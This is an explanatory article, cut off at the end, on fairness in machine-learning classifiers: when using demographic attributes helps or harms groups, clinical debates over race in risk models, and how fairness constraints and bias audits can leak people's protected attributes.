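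With group thresholds, a policymaker can at least look at 0.56 and 0.36 and judge whether the difference is acceptable, which is much harder to do with the penalty weight λ in a training procedure. They can also choose which applicants are made worse off. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, would give both groups an approval rate of 62.5% without denying a loan to anyone who would have been approved under the single threshold. Accuracy would then be 69.75%, less than half a percentage point below the best possible with equal approval rates.

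## When using demographic data makes predictions worse for some groups

Using a protected attribute such as race, sex or age cannot make predictions worse if the designer knows the true probabilities. But real developers have limited data, and they usually fit one model to everybody by minimising the average error. Adding the attribute can make that model more accurate overall but less accurate for some of the people whose attribute it uses. This can happen even when nobody has asked for equal approval rates, so it is a separate problem from the accuracy lost by setting different thresholds to close a gap between groups.

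### The fair use conditions

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a minimum standard for using group membership in a model. They compare an attribute-aware model h with a blind model h_0, trained on the same records without the attribute. A group g may be a combination, such as women over 60. Write R_g(h, g′) for the error rate that members of g would get from h if they reported that they belonged to g′. "Fair use" then requires, for every group g:

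R_g(h, g) ≤ R_g(h_0) (rationality), and

R_g(h, g) ≤ R_g(h, g′) for every other group g′ (envy-freeness).

Rationality means that a group does at least as well with the aware model as with the blind one. Envy-freeness means that no group would get better predictions by reporting another group's label. (Divol and Gaucher's "envy" is different, since it concerns people within one group.) Checking both conditions requires only one extra model but many comparisons. With six groups, rationality requires 6 comparisons and envy-freeness requires 30.

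The researchers illustrate the problem with a model that screens 1,152 patients for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The model uses logistic regression, which estimates risk by adding up weighted features, and its features include each patient's sex and age group.

| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age | Change (points) |
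|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | −11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | +2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | −1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | −0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | +2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | −2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | −1.0 |

Using sex and age lowers the overall training error by one percentage point but makes predictions worse for men under 30 and women over 60. Both groups are small, so an increase of 2.8 points among 49 men is only one or two extra mistakes, and 2.6 points among 123 women is about three. The table alone is therefore weak evidence that the model would harm these groups in use, although the researchers report that the same effects appeared in test data.

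The wider evidence comes from six clinical datasets, most of them about deaths in intensive care. With the standard design for clinical models, a logistic regression with one extra term for each attribute value, at least one group had a statistically significant violation in its error rate in four of the six datasets. The count was five for how well the model ranks patients by risk, and also five for how closely its probabilities match actual frequencies. The tests used a 10% significance level, which allows some false alarms. If four groups neither gained nor lost, independent tests would still flag at least one of them about a third of the time.

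The benefits of the standard design were small too. On patients held back from training, adding the attributes lowered overall error in only one of the six datasets, by 0.3 percentage points.

One case study used data on 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury who were on continuous dialysis, about half of whom died. According to the paper's results table, adding sex and race to the model lowered the error rate by 8.1 points for white men and by 2.0 to 6.6 points for the three groups of women. It raised the error rate by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men in the "other" category, both statistically significant increases. The error rate for men in the "other" category would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race.

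A hospital could undo the harm to both groups by using predictions from the model without demographic data for them. Demographic data had improved predictions for Black women, but the model was still wrong about 55.5% of them, which is worse than random guessing. A model trained only on Black women cut their error rate by more than 30 percentage points.

### How one model fails a group

One cause is that the model is too simple to represent how attributes combine. Suriyakumar and colleagues construct a case with 101 patients. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, and none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model that doesn't use age or sex, and has no other information, predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 errors.

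Suppose the model gives each patient a score of c, plus a if they are young and b if they are female, and predicts disease when the score is above zero. It is right about older men only if c < 0, and right about young men and older women only if c + a > 0 and c + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives 2c + a + b > 0, so c + a + b > −c > 0. A model that is right about all three groups must therefore predict disease in young women too. It is wrong about all 24 young women, whereas the blind model was right about all of them. But the total number of errors falls from 50 to 24, so a developer who looks only at the total will choose this model.

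An extra term for patients who are both young and female would solve this. But the same problem can arise with ordinary features, for example if high blood pressure predicts danger much more strongly in one group than in another. A model that only raises or lowers each group's baseline cannot capture that difference.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, measured how bad this can get. They define the "cost of coupling" of a type of model as

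the largest value, over all possible populations, of (error of the best single model − error of the best set of separate models, one per group).

They proved that this cost is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, even when the single model receives the group as an input. In the 101-patient case, the single model misclassifies about 24% of patients, while separate models for men and women would make no mistakes. If the cost is positive, there are also populations in which, under any single model, at least one group would do better by that amount with another model of the same type.

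Choosing between models by their average performance can also leave a group with no benefit from revealing its membership. In another constructed example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, a model can use only one of two diagnostic tests. The first test cuts group B's errors from 20 to 5, and the second cuts group A's from 20 to 10. Each test leaves the other group's errors at 20. The developer picks the first test because it results in 25 total errors instead of 30, so members of group A reveal their group but get no better predictions.

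Using group membership can also add errors when the training data include too few members of a group. Suppose that 60 of a group's 125 members in the training data are ill, 65 are not, and no other feature helps predict illness. A model that knows the group predicts "healthy" for all its members, which produces five fewer errors in the training data than predicting "ill". But if 130 in every 250 members of the group in the wider population are ill, predicting "healthy" produces ten more errors per 250 people than predicting "ill". Suriyakumar and colleagues give a formula for how many people a group needs before a gain in training reliably carries over to new cases. The number grows with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain half as large requires about four times as many people.

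### Separate classifiers and selective experts

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate classifier for each group, which they call "decoupling". Their procedure first trains several classifiers per group, each approving a different number of the group's members. It then picks one for each group so that the combination minimises a joint loss, such as a weighted sum of the error rate and the gap in approval rates. This works with any standard learning algorithm, as long as more errors never lower the joint loss when the number approved in each group stays the same. Decoupling improved results on many of 47 public datasets and worsened them on far fewer. The datasets came without protected attributes, so the researchers used the first yes-or-no feature in each as a stand-in.

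Results on real demographic groups are more mixed. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that separate models lowered the overall test error in five of their six datasets, by up to 7 points. But in four of the six, the worst-affected group lost between 7.8 and 23.3 points compared with the blind model. Some of these figures rest on very few people (the heart disease dataset had 181 patients, and only a fifth of them were in the test set). Having little data per group is also the main weakness of separate models, since each model learns only from its own group. Every new attribute multiplies the number of groups, so two age bands, two sexes and two racial categories already make eight. Dwork and colleagues suggest transfer learning, which lets a small group's model also use data from other groups, but they say it is unclear how far to subdivide a population. Other methods avoid this question by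 learning which groups to use.

A more recent method, from *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), chooses for each group between a separate model and a pooled one. It starts with a pooled model already trained on everyone's images, then trains an "expert" for each group. Each expert has its own final classifier and uses an internal representation of the image that was trained to differ between groups. The method then compares each expert with the pooled model on a validation set, which is data kept aside for such choices. One version uses whichever model is better for each group. Another picks the combination with the smallest accuracy gap between groups, provided no group does worse than under the pooled model.

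The table shows AUC on three medical tasks. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 50%. Each cell gives the overall AUC, then the AUC for the worst-off group.

| Task and attribute | Pooled model | Separate classifiers | Selective experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease, age | 84.1%, 75.1% | 83.9%, 73.7% | 84.6%, 76.0% |
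| Skin disease, sex | 84.1%, 82.8% | 83.6%, 82.2% | 84.8%, 83.5% |
| Chest X-rays, race | 82.3%, 81.7% | 82.3%, 81.9% | 82.4%, 82.2% |
| Glaucoma, sex | 81.6%, 80.5% | 84.4%, 84.2% | 82.3%, 81.2% |
| Glaucoma, race | 82.6%, 78.1% | 84.8%, 80.4% | 82.8%, 78.6% |

On the skin data, where group sizes are uneven, ordinary separate classifiers made results worse for the worst-off group, while the selective experts improved them slightly. Ordinary separate classifiers did clearly better than the selective experts on the glaucoma data, which has equal numbers from three racial groups and nearly equal numbers of men and women. The advantage of the selective experts is that their average result over three runs was never worse than the pooled model's for the worst-off group, including on two sets of face images.

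That protection depends on the validation data resembling the patients the model will later be used on. In one glaucoma run, the method kept the pooled model for a group even though that group's expert would have performed slightly better. The method also weakens privacy, because training pushes the internal representation to encode each patient's group, and anyone with access to the representation should find the group easy to infer.

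### Whether clinical models should use race

Doctors and researchers have argued about these issues mostly in connection with race. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* notes that using race as a predictor has come under growing scrutiny because of evidence that it may create or worsen health inequalities.

Some of the strongest evidence for keeping demographic data comes from a model that estimates a woman's risk of advanced breast cancer over six years, which helps decide how often to screen her and whether to add further imaging. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* compares versions with and without race and ethnicity. Among Black women, the full model predicted the right number of cancers, while the version without race and ethnicity predicted only 61% as many as occurred. The full model rated 75.3% of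 the Black women who developed advanced cancer at intermediate or high risk, but the other version rated only 47.5% that way. As a result, many of these women could have missed extra screening.

The model without race predicted 28% too many cancers among Asian women. But it rated 16.7% of those who developed advanced cancer as intermediate or high risk, compared with 6.1% for the model with race. A model can therefore predict a group's average risk accurately and still miss nearly everyone in the group who develops the disease.

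The case for leaving race out is based on a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports the same overall accuracy with and without race, but large changes in the true positive rate, the share of admitted patients the model identified in advance.

| Patients | Accuracy, without and with race | True positive rate, without and with race |
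|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8%, 76.8% | 61.3%, 59.2% |
| White | 75.0%, 74.8% | 64.7%, 65.4% |
| Black | 78.6%, 78.8% | 53.5%, 43.2% |
| Hispanic | 79.6%, 80.4% | 48.9%, 38.9% |
| Asian | 80.0%, 79.7% | 58.0%, 54.5% |

Adding race made the model slightly more accurate for Black and Hispanic patients because it raised fewer false alarms about them. The model meets the rationality condition for both groups when judged by error rate, but falls far short when judged by how many of the patients who will need a bed it identifies. The fair use conditions therefore give little guidance until someone decides which errors count.

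The two models also predict different kinds of outcome. One predicts advanced cancer, a medical condition whose diagnosis depends partly on who gets screened, while the other predicts whether hospital staff will decide to admit a patient. If staff admitted Black patients less readily than equally ill white patients, a model that uses race could reproduce that pattern more closely than one that doesn't.

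Race often adds little to a model's predictions once the model has better inputs. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a review, describes a calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The original gave Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower chance than white women. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic hypertension and performed equally well. PREVENT, the American Heart Association's heart-risk model, uses biomarkers, medication history and measures of deprivation instead of race, and predicts about as well as the older model across racial groups.

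*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* instead supports including race when predicting heart risk. In the study's cohort, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. The researchers kept race in their model because deprivation scores based on postcodes can misdescribe individuals. They estimate that dropping race would understate an average Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points, based on the weight on race in the fitted model. The understatement might be smaller if the model were refitted without race, because some of that weight could shift to other inputs.

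On this evidence, race is useful in a model when it carries information about risk that the other inputs miss, so its usefulness can differ between diseases and can change as hospitals record better data. Suriyakumar and colleagues would include race only where a test shows a gain. They also warn that race can act as a "smoke screen", making differences that come from social conditions look innate. If a hospital records race only to audit a model, they want the hospital to tell patients that.

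### Disclosure as a trade

A person who gets nothing in return for revealing an attribute has no reason to reveal it. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, describe the decision as a trade. Someone who reports the information r gets

u(r) = b(r) − c(r),

where the benefit b rises as predictions become more accurate and the cost c rises, or at least does not fall, with each further attribute. If a model violates rationality for a group, its members pay the cost and get worse predictions too. If it violates envy-freeness, they have a reason to lie. Meeting both conditions is still not enough to make disclosure worthwhile, because a gain of half a percentage point may not persuade someone to reveal that they have HIV.

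This reasoning assumes that people want accurate predictions. Patients usually do, but a loan applicant wants to be approved. If groups have different cut-offs, someone in a group with a higher cut-off would do better to hide their group membership, however accurate the system is. Both research teams exclude cases in which people prefer a particular answer to an accurate one, such as a risk score that affects who gets an organ transplant.

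Joren and colleagues design "participatory systems", in which people choose at prediction time whether to report an attribute. Anyone who reports nothing must get predictions at least as good as the blind model's, and each disclosure must improve accuracy on average for the people who make it. The simplest version lets people report everything or nothing. A sequential version asks for one attribute at a time and shows the expected gain. The algorithm that builds it trains many models, assigns the best one to each combination of answers, and removes any request that does not reliably help. In a system that predicts deaths in intensive care, reporting their age lowers the expected error by 21.5 points for HIV-positive patients over 30. Those under 30 would gain nothing, so the system removes the option for them.

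The sequential system made fewer errors than a standard aware model on all six clinical datasets tested, and it requested less data.

| Dataset | Standard aware model: error | Sequential system: error | Share of attributes requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 29.1% | 24.3% | 58% |
| Heart failure (cardiogenic shock), eICU records | 21.4% | 10.2% | 83% |
| Heart failure (cardiogenic shock), MIMIC records | 19.4% | 15.7% | 92% |
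| Colon cancer | 37.0% | 36.1% | 75% |
| Lung cancer | 19.6% | 18.9% | 58% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 20.4% | 11.1% | 75% |

Most of this improvement came from using several models, and little from the freedom to opt out. On the sleep apnea data, opting out alone reduced the error from 29.1% to 28.9%. The largest reduction, on the eICU records, calls for some caution because the test set had about 268 patients in eight groups, and because Suriyakumar and colleagues found that separate models slightly raised the overall error on the same dataset when they divided patients into four groups. In the MIMIC data, predictions for one group were still significantly worse than under the blind model. The experiments assumed that everyone discloses their data whenever it improves their predictions, so they do not show what real patients would do.

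A simpler way to let people opt out is to guess the missing attribute from their other features and feed the guess to the aware model. This can give them worse predictions than if the model had never used the attribute. In one version of the intensive care model, guessing led to an overall error of 29.4%, 7.7 percentage points higher than the blind model's.

Declining to share data can itself reveal information. If only patients under 30 gain nothing from reporting their age, and only they withhold it, a missing age shows that a patient is under 30. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a health insurer that offers customers a fitness app. People who use such apps tend to exercise more, so a model trained on both users and non-users learns to treat a missing fitness score as a sign of poor health. In the paper's experiments, the average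 prediction for people who withheld data could be almost 20% worse than their other data justified.

Their solution, Protected User Consent, uses two formulas. Let b be the features that everyone provides and z the optional one. The model predicts

E[Y | b] for someone who withholds z, and

E[Y | b, z, shared] for someone who provides it.

The first is an average over everyone with the same basic features, including people who shared their data, so the model cannot penalise people merely for refusing to share theirs. The researchers prove that the best model of this kind has no greater prediction error over the whole population than a model that uses only b.

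That guarantee does not cover the insurer's income. Suppose that half the customers with the same basic features use the app and cost $4,000 a year on average, while the other half decline and cost $8,000. An unrestricted model would predict $8,000 for the second half, but the protected model predicts the overall average, $6,000. If the insurer charges these predictions as premiums, it collects an average of $5,000 per customer and pays out $6,000. All customers would probably have to cover the $1,000 difference through higher premiums.

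### What the public says about these choices

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States to choose between accuracy, fairness and privacy in automated decisions. Each participant considered one of four settings. The questions about fairness and privacy used two kinds of privacy risk. In one, an employee could tell whether a particular person's sensitive data had been used to train the system. This data was about wealth in the prison setting, a criminal record in hiring, minority status in mortgages and mental illness in insurance. In the other, an employee could estimate how many women were in the training data. The table gives the majority choice in each case.

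| Setting | Accuracy or fairness | Fairness or hiding whose data were used | Fairness or hiding the number of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentencing | Accuracy, 80% | Fairness, 63% | Fairness, 73% |
| Hiring | Accuracy, 68% | Fairness, 76% | Fairness, 67% |
| Mortgages | Accuracy, 75% | Privacy, 60% | Privacy, 57% |
| Health insurance | Accuracy, 78% | Privacy, 54% | Privacy, 56% |

The wording of the options probably contributed to participants' strong preference for accuracy. The researchers described bias as favouring people with brown hair, which is milder than racial discrimination, and the only option without bias gave "highly incorrect" results. Participants could not choose to give up a point or two of accuracy for a large gain in fairness, a trade that group thresholds often offer. Many also regarded wrong results as unfair in themselves, so they may not have thought they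 were giving up fairness.

Answers about privacy varied significantly with the setting. Some participants thought employers should know about criminal records, which may explain why so few in the hiring group chose to protect those records. In the mortgage setting, several thought privacy protected against discrimination, and one wanted to "keep client demographic private so they have a fair chance".

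Participants' comments in the survey suggest that the cost of disclosing demographic data, c in Joren and colleagues' formula, includes the fear of discrimination. One participant thought that exposing such data could "deter minority applicants from applying at all". The survey did not ask whether people would give a classifier their own race or sex in return for better predictions.

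## What a fair classifier reveals about a person's group

When people tell a lender their race or sex, the lender's decisions may reveal it to others. If the lender uses a different threshold for each group, its decisions depend on the applicant's group, so someone who sees a decision may be able to infer the applicant's race or sex.

In attribute inference, an observer uses a classifier's decision or score for a person to guess that person's group. The observer has records of other people whose group is known, and guesses the group in which that output is more common. Some observers also know the person's other features. Their accuracy should be compared with what they could achieve from those features alone, as well as with the 50% balanced accuracy of blind guessing, because a person's job or income may reveal their sex without the classifier.

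### The leak in the two-group example

In the worked example, group 1 makes up 70% of applicants and has scores from 0.2 to 1, while group 0 has scores from 0 to 0.8. With a single threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0. Someone who knows only that an applicant got a loan can then raise the probability of group 1 from 70% to

0.7 × 0.625 / (0.7 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.375) = 79.5%.

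After a refusal, the probability falls to 58.3%. If the lender instead sets a threshold of 0.56 for one group and 0.36 for the other, it approves 55% of each group, so the probability stays at 70% after either decision. This observer then learns nothing about the applicant's group from the decision, even though the lender now uses the group directly to make it.

Now suppose the observer also knows the applicant's score x and the two thresholds, as an employee of another bank that bought the same credit score might. If x is between 0.36 and 0.56, the lender approves members of group 0 and refuses members of group 1, so the decision reveals the group with certainty. A quarter of each group has a score in this range. Before the decision, the odds on these people's group were 70 to 30, the same as for applicants in general, because scores between 0.2 and 0.8 are equally common in both groups.

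The best blind rule with equal approval rates approves everyone with x above 0.5 or below 0.2. Its decisions depend only on x, so they reveal nothing about a person's group beyond what x already reveals. But the rule is about five percentage points less accurate than the group thresholds.

The table compares the rules. The last two columns give the observer's best balanced accuracy.

| Rule | Lender's accuracy | Observer sees the decision | Observer also knows x and the rule |
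|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 71.25% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Group thresholds, gap of 10 points | 70.87% | 55% | 70% |
| Group thresholds, no gap | 70.2% | 50% | 75% |
| Best blind rule, no gap | 65.25% | 50% | 62.5% |

The 62.5% in the last column comes from x alone, since only group 0 has scores below 0.2 and only group 1 has scores above 0.8. Group thresholds therefore add 12.5 points to the leak, not 25.

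Moving both thresholds does little to reduce the number of applicants whose group is exposed. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 would also give equal approval rates, but a quarter of each group would again score between them. The lender can choose which applicants to expose, but it can expose fewer only by accepting a larger gap in approval rates or much lower accuracy. Publishing the thresholds lets outsiders judge whether they are acceptable, but it also makes it easier to infer an applicant's group.

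### When fairness limits attribute inference

For an observer who sees only a yes-or-no decision, Aalmoes and colleagues prove that the highest possible balanced accuracy is

½ × (1 + gap in approval rates).

The proof compares the observer's options. Let a_1 and a_0 be the approval rates of the two groups. Guessing group 1 after an approval and group 0 after a refusal gives a balanced accuracy of ½(a_1 + 1 − a_0). The opposite strategy gives ½(a_0 + 1 − a_1), and naming the same group every time gives ½. The formula above gives the highest of these values. A gap of 25 points therefore allows a balanced accuracy of up to 62.5%, and under demographic parity the observer can do no better than chance.

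Scores reveal nothing about a person's group only if they have the same distribution in both groups. This is a stricter condition than equal approval rates at one cut-off.

Aalmoes and colleagues tested two ways of training a blind classifier. Exponentiated gradient retrains a classifier repeatedly, reweighting the training records to shrink the gap, and then picks one of the resulting classifiers at random for each decision. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict the group from the classifier's score, while training the classifier to make that prediction less accurate. The table shows how well an observer could infer race and sex before either correction. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy from decisions, then from scores.

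| Dataset and prediction | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| CENSUS, income above $50,000 | 56%, 61% | 58%, 68% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 62%, 62% | 57%, 57% |
| MEPS, heavy use of medical care | 53%, 60% | 55%, 62% |
| LFW, age over 35 from a photograph | 61%, 61% | 78%, 79% |

With exponentiated gradient set to demographic parity, inference from decisions fell to about 50%. Adversarial debiasing lowered inference from scores to about the same level. Both methods still worked when the observer's background records came from a different US state than the training data. Both also made the classifiers less accurate. Exponentiated gradient lowered accuracy by 15% on CENSUS and 5% on MEPS. Zeng and colleagues lost only 1.7 points on similar census data when they used group thresholds to nearly close the gap, so blindness to group may account for much of the loss.

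The experiments also show how a weak attack can make a classifier look private. About 90% of the people in CENSUS are white, so an attack that predicts whichever race has an estimated probability above 50% will nearly always predict "white". Using the classifier's scores, this attack had a balanced accuracy of 50%. A better cut-off raised that to 61% on the same classifier.

Equalized odds gives weaker protection because it leaves a gap in approval rates whenever the groups' base rates differ. For example, the 12-point gap calculated earlier allows someone to guess a person's group from the decision with a balanced accuracy of 56%. In three of the datasets, base rates differed by 5 to 27 points.

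These guarantees apply only when an observer sees a single output. A second output can undo them. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inferred gender with 47.5% accuracy from a face classifier's scores after a fairness correction, and with 75.2% accuracy when they also had its scores from before the correction.

### Using a fairness constraint to reconstruct the training data

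If an organisation uses the protected attribute only in training and then announces that its classifier satisfies demographic parity, the announcement itself reveals information about the people in the training data.

Suppose an observer knows the features of 100 people in the training set and the classifier's decision on each. From the features, the observer guesses that each group has 50 people, which would mean the classifier approved 30 people in group 1 and 20 in group 0. If the true approval rates are equal, each group must contain as many approved people as refused ones, because half of the 100 people were approved. But the guessed group 1 has ten more approved people than refused ones. Moving one person into or out of the group changes this difference by one, so at least ten guesses must be wrong. The observer therefore changes the ten least certain guesses among the approved people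 placed in group 1 and the refused people placed in group 0.

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues automated this method in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022). Their observer knows everything about the training records except the protected attribute, and has separate records from the same population that include it. A model trained on the separate records makes an initial guess of the attribute for each training record. An optimisation program then finds the changes to these guesses that satisfy the constraint with the lowest total penalty, where changing a more confident guess adds a larger penalty.

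The table shows the share of people whose attribute the observer guessed correctly. This is plain accuracy, so 50% is not the baseline. The classifiers used group thresholds.

| Dataset and attribute | First guess | Corrected, demographic parity | Corrected, equalized odds | Corrected, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 80.8% | 85.1% | 83.9% | 81.0% |
| Health coverage, age group | 86.1% | 87.4% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
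| ACS Income, race | 69.0% | 75.6% | 73.7% | 69.3% |

The observer learns most from the features, but the constraint improves the guess by up to 6.6 points. Equal opportunity adds little because it concerns only people with positive labels, a minority in these datasets. An observer who had already used the decisions for the first guess still improved from 81.4% to 85.8% on Adult under demographic parity, so the gain does not come merely from seeing the decisions. Exponentiated gradient gave gains of similar size, which grew as the constraint became stricter.

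Keeping the constraint secret helped little in Ferry and colleagues' tests, although Aalmoes and colleagues object that organisations are unlikely to reveal how they trained a model. Ferry and colleagues' observer measured the classifier's gaps on the separate records and assumed that the constraint applied to the smallest one. When the true constraint was demographic parity, the observer identified it in 95% of runs on Adult and 80% on ACS Income, and the corrected guesses were at most 1.3 points less accurate on average than when the observer knew the constraint. Legal standards can also make the constraint easy to guess.

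Ferry and colleagues don't expect differential privacy to stop the correction either, though it may weaken the first guesses. The correction relies on a fact about whole groups, while differential privacy limits the influence of single records. They argue this from the definition of differential privacy and do not test it.

Their results are compatible with those of Aalmoes and colleagues. Under demographic parity, decisions alone do not indicate a person's group. But an observer who also has everyone's features can use the knowledge that parity holds to rule out many otherwise plausible guesses about people's groups.

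Fairness may still help to hide the overall make-up of the training data, such as whether it contained mostly men or mostly women. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) studies an observer who tries to tell which of two populations a model was trained on. It shows that the observer's advantage is at most the equalized odds gap multiplied by a number, no greater than 1, that measures how much the populations differ in group membership. On ACS Income, fair finetuning cut the observer's advantage from about 15% to under 4%. But the proof covers only an observer who compares overall rates of positive predictions. The method also trains the model further on people from the other population, which should by itself make the two cases harder to tell apart.

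### Why some people are more exposed than others

An average can hide a serious risk to a few people. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) studies models that take the protected attribute as an input. The observer knows a training record's other features and its true label, but not the protected attribute, such as whether the person is married. To guess it, the observer submits the record twice, once as "married" and once as "single". If only one version produces the true label, the observer guesses that value. If both do, the observer chooses the version with the more confident prediction, and if neither does, the one with the less confident prediction.

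This works best where the attribute and the label are strongly correlated. If most high earners in one occupation are married, the model predicts a high income with more confidence when the input is "married". The observer can measure how confidence changes between the two versions of the input to find the occupations or states where guesses are most reliable, without knowing anyone's true marital status. They then attack only people in those groups.

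It is less clear how much of this success comes from the model. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that existing attacks of this kind mostly did no better than imputation, or guessing the missing value from correlations in other data. The table therefore includes imputation by an observer with data from the same population. Each cell gives plain accuracy for everyone, then for the people the observer chose to target.

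| Dataset and attribute | Share targeted | Querying the model | Imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, marital status | 10% | 70.0%, 86.7% | 74.5%, 77.9% |
| Census19, marital status | 5% | 62.6%, 73.3% | 65.4%, 66.9% |
| Texas-100X, sex | 1% | 61.0%, 100% | 59.3%, 78.4% |

On Adult and Census19, imputation worked better across the whole population, but querying the model worked better on the most exposed people. The Adult result is the most realistic because the researchers used that data unchanged. In the other two datasets, they sampled records to give each state or patient category a different correlation, which created much of the variation. Querying's advantage on Adult also depends on how the observer picks targets. When both attacks used occupation alone, querying reached 81.6% and imputation 81.5%.

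Kabir and colleagues reply that real observers rarely have such well-matched data. With mismatched data, imputation was right about only 65.1% of people in the Adult dataset. This is a good reason to worry about the queries, though an observer who knows someone's income, job and other details already has a lot of data from somewhere.

An equalized odds constraint, which requires the classifier to have equal error rates across groups, hardly reduced the unequal exposure. On Census19, the attack was 12.5 points more accurate for one sex than for the other, and the constraint narrowed the gap only to 11.5 points. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2.5 points for men and 7.9 for women.

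The researchers' own defence, Balanced Correlation, changes the training data instead. It finds the group with the weakest correlation between the protected attribute and the label, then samples records from every other group so that their correlations match it. For men and women in Census19, this cut the difference in attack accuracy from 12.5 points to 2.1, while using two-thirds of the data and barely changing the model's accuracy. Across the 51 states (counting Washington, DC), the difference fell from 22.9 points to 10.9, and attack accuracy in the most exposed state fell from 73.8% to 62.9%.

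The defence requires everyone's protected attribute, and it balances only the groups the developer chooses. It also removes a real pattern from the data, which could reduce accuracy more in tasks where that pattern matters.

### How bias audits reveal individuals

Developers who never see the protected attribute can still recover it from audit results. In the setup Hamman and colleagues study, a compliance team holds the attribute and tells the developers each model's approval gap between groups. Suppose the test data contain 90 people in group 1 and 10 in group 0, and the developers submit a model that approves one person and refuses the other 99. If that person belongs to group 1, the approval rates are 1/90 for group 1 and zero for group 0, a gap of +1.1 percentage points. If the person belongs to group 0, the rates are zero and 1/10, a gap of −10 points. From either gap, the developers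 can work out the person's group and the sizes of both groups.

A compliance team would probably notice a model that approves only one person. But comparing two ordinary models that differ in one decision, as described earlier, reveals the same information. Reporting the gap without its sign doesn't prevent this, because its size still depends on the person's group (1.1 for one, 10 for the other). If the groups are the same size, the developers can submit a model that approves two people, and the gap is zero if those people belong to different groups.

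Repeating this for each person would take about as many queries as there are people. Far fewer are enough when one group is small, because only a short list of names has to be found. The number needed grows in proportion to

N_0 × log(n/N_0),

where n is the number of people and N_0 the size of the smaller group. Hamman and colleagues tested this on 100 people from Adult, about a tenth of them Black. They made 40 models by adding small random amounts to one model's scores. The models had an average accuracy of 86%, so they would have looked like ordinary candidates, and their 40 approval gaps revealed the race of all 100 people. With 25 models, the balanced accuracy was 63%. For 1,000 people, 400 models revealed everyone's race.

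Telling a developer only whether a model is "fair" or "unfair" can still reveal people's demographic attributes. Ferry and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a developer sent a series of models to a third party, learned only whether each was fair, and used the answers to reconstruct the attributes.

The compliance team can protect individuals by adding random noise that is large compared with one person's effect on the answer. Differential privacy makes this precise, but the amount of noise depends on how the team measures that effect. The standard Laplace mechanism adds enough noise for the worst-case dataset, in which the smaller group has two members and moving one of them to the other group can change the gap by about 50 percentage points. For one query about 1,000 people at ε = 1, the answer would have a 50% chance of being wrong by more than 35 percentage points, which makes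 the audit useless.

Hamman and colleagues instead base the noise on the actual group sizes. They use "smooth sensitivity", which changes only gradually from one dataset to the next, so that the amount of noise does not itself reveal a person's group. If 100 of the 1,000 people belong to the smaller group, changing one person's group moves the gap by at most about 1.1 points. Under their formula, the error exceeds 6.7 points half the time, which hides the individual but still lets the team detect a large disparity.

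The method does not help with very small groups. For a group of ten people out of 100, the same formula gives a typical error of 81 points, worse than the standard method's 35. In a test with 40 queries and very weak privacy (ε = 100), the researchers report an average error of only 0.07 points, against 2.8 for the standard method. But their formula implies a typical error of about 27 points for a group of ten, so this result is hard to rely on.

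Adding noise to the counts behind the gap can work better. *Access Denied* (2025) finds that auditors can calculate group fairness measures accurately from differentially private tables of correct and incorrect decisions, unless ε is very low and samples are small. Suppose the team publishes how many people in each group the model approved and refused. Changing one person's group lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so Laplace noise with an average size of 2 is enough for ε = 1. The approval rate for a group of 100 would usually be off by only one or two percentage points.

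Noise protects people only if the team also limits the number of answers. If developers could ask the same question repeatedly and get fresh noise each time, they could remove most of the noise by averaging the answers. With a total budget of ε = 1 split evenly across 40 models, each answer gets ε = 1/40, and the average noise in each count rises from 2 people to 80.

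## What a fair classifier reveals about its training records

A classifier can also reveal whose records it was trained on. A membership inference attack works out whether someone's record was in the training data, and it succeeds when the model treats those records differently from new ones. Fairness methods change how closely a model fits each group's records, and researchers have found that this makes the attack easier in some cases and harder in others.

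### How an attacker recognises a training record

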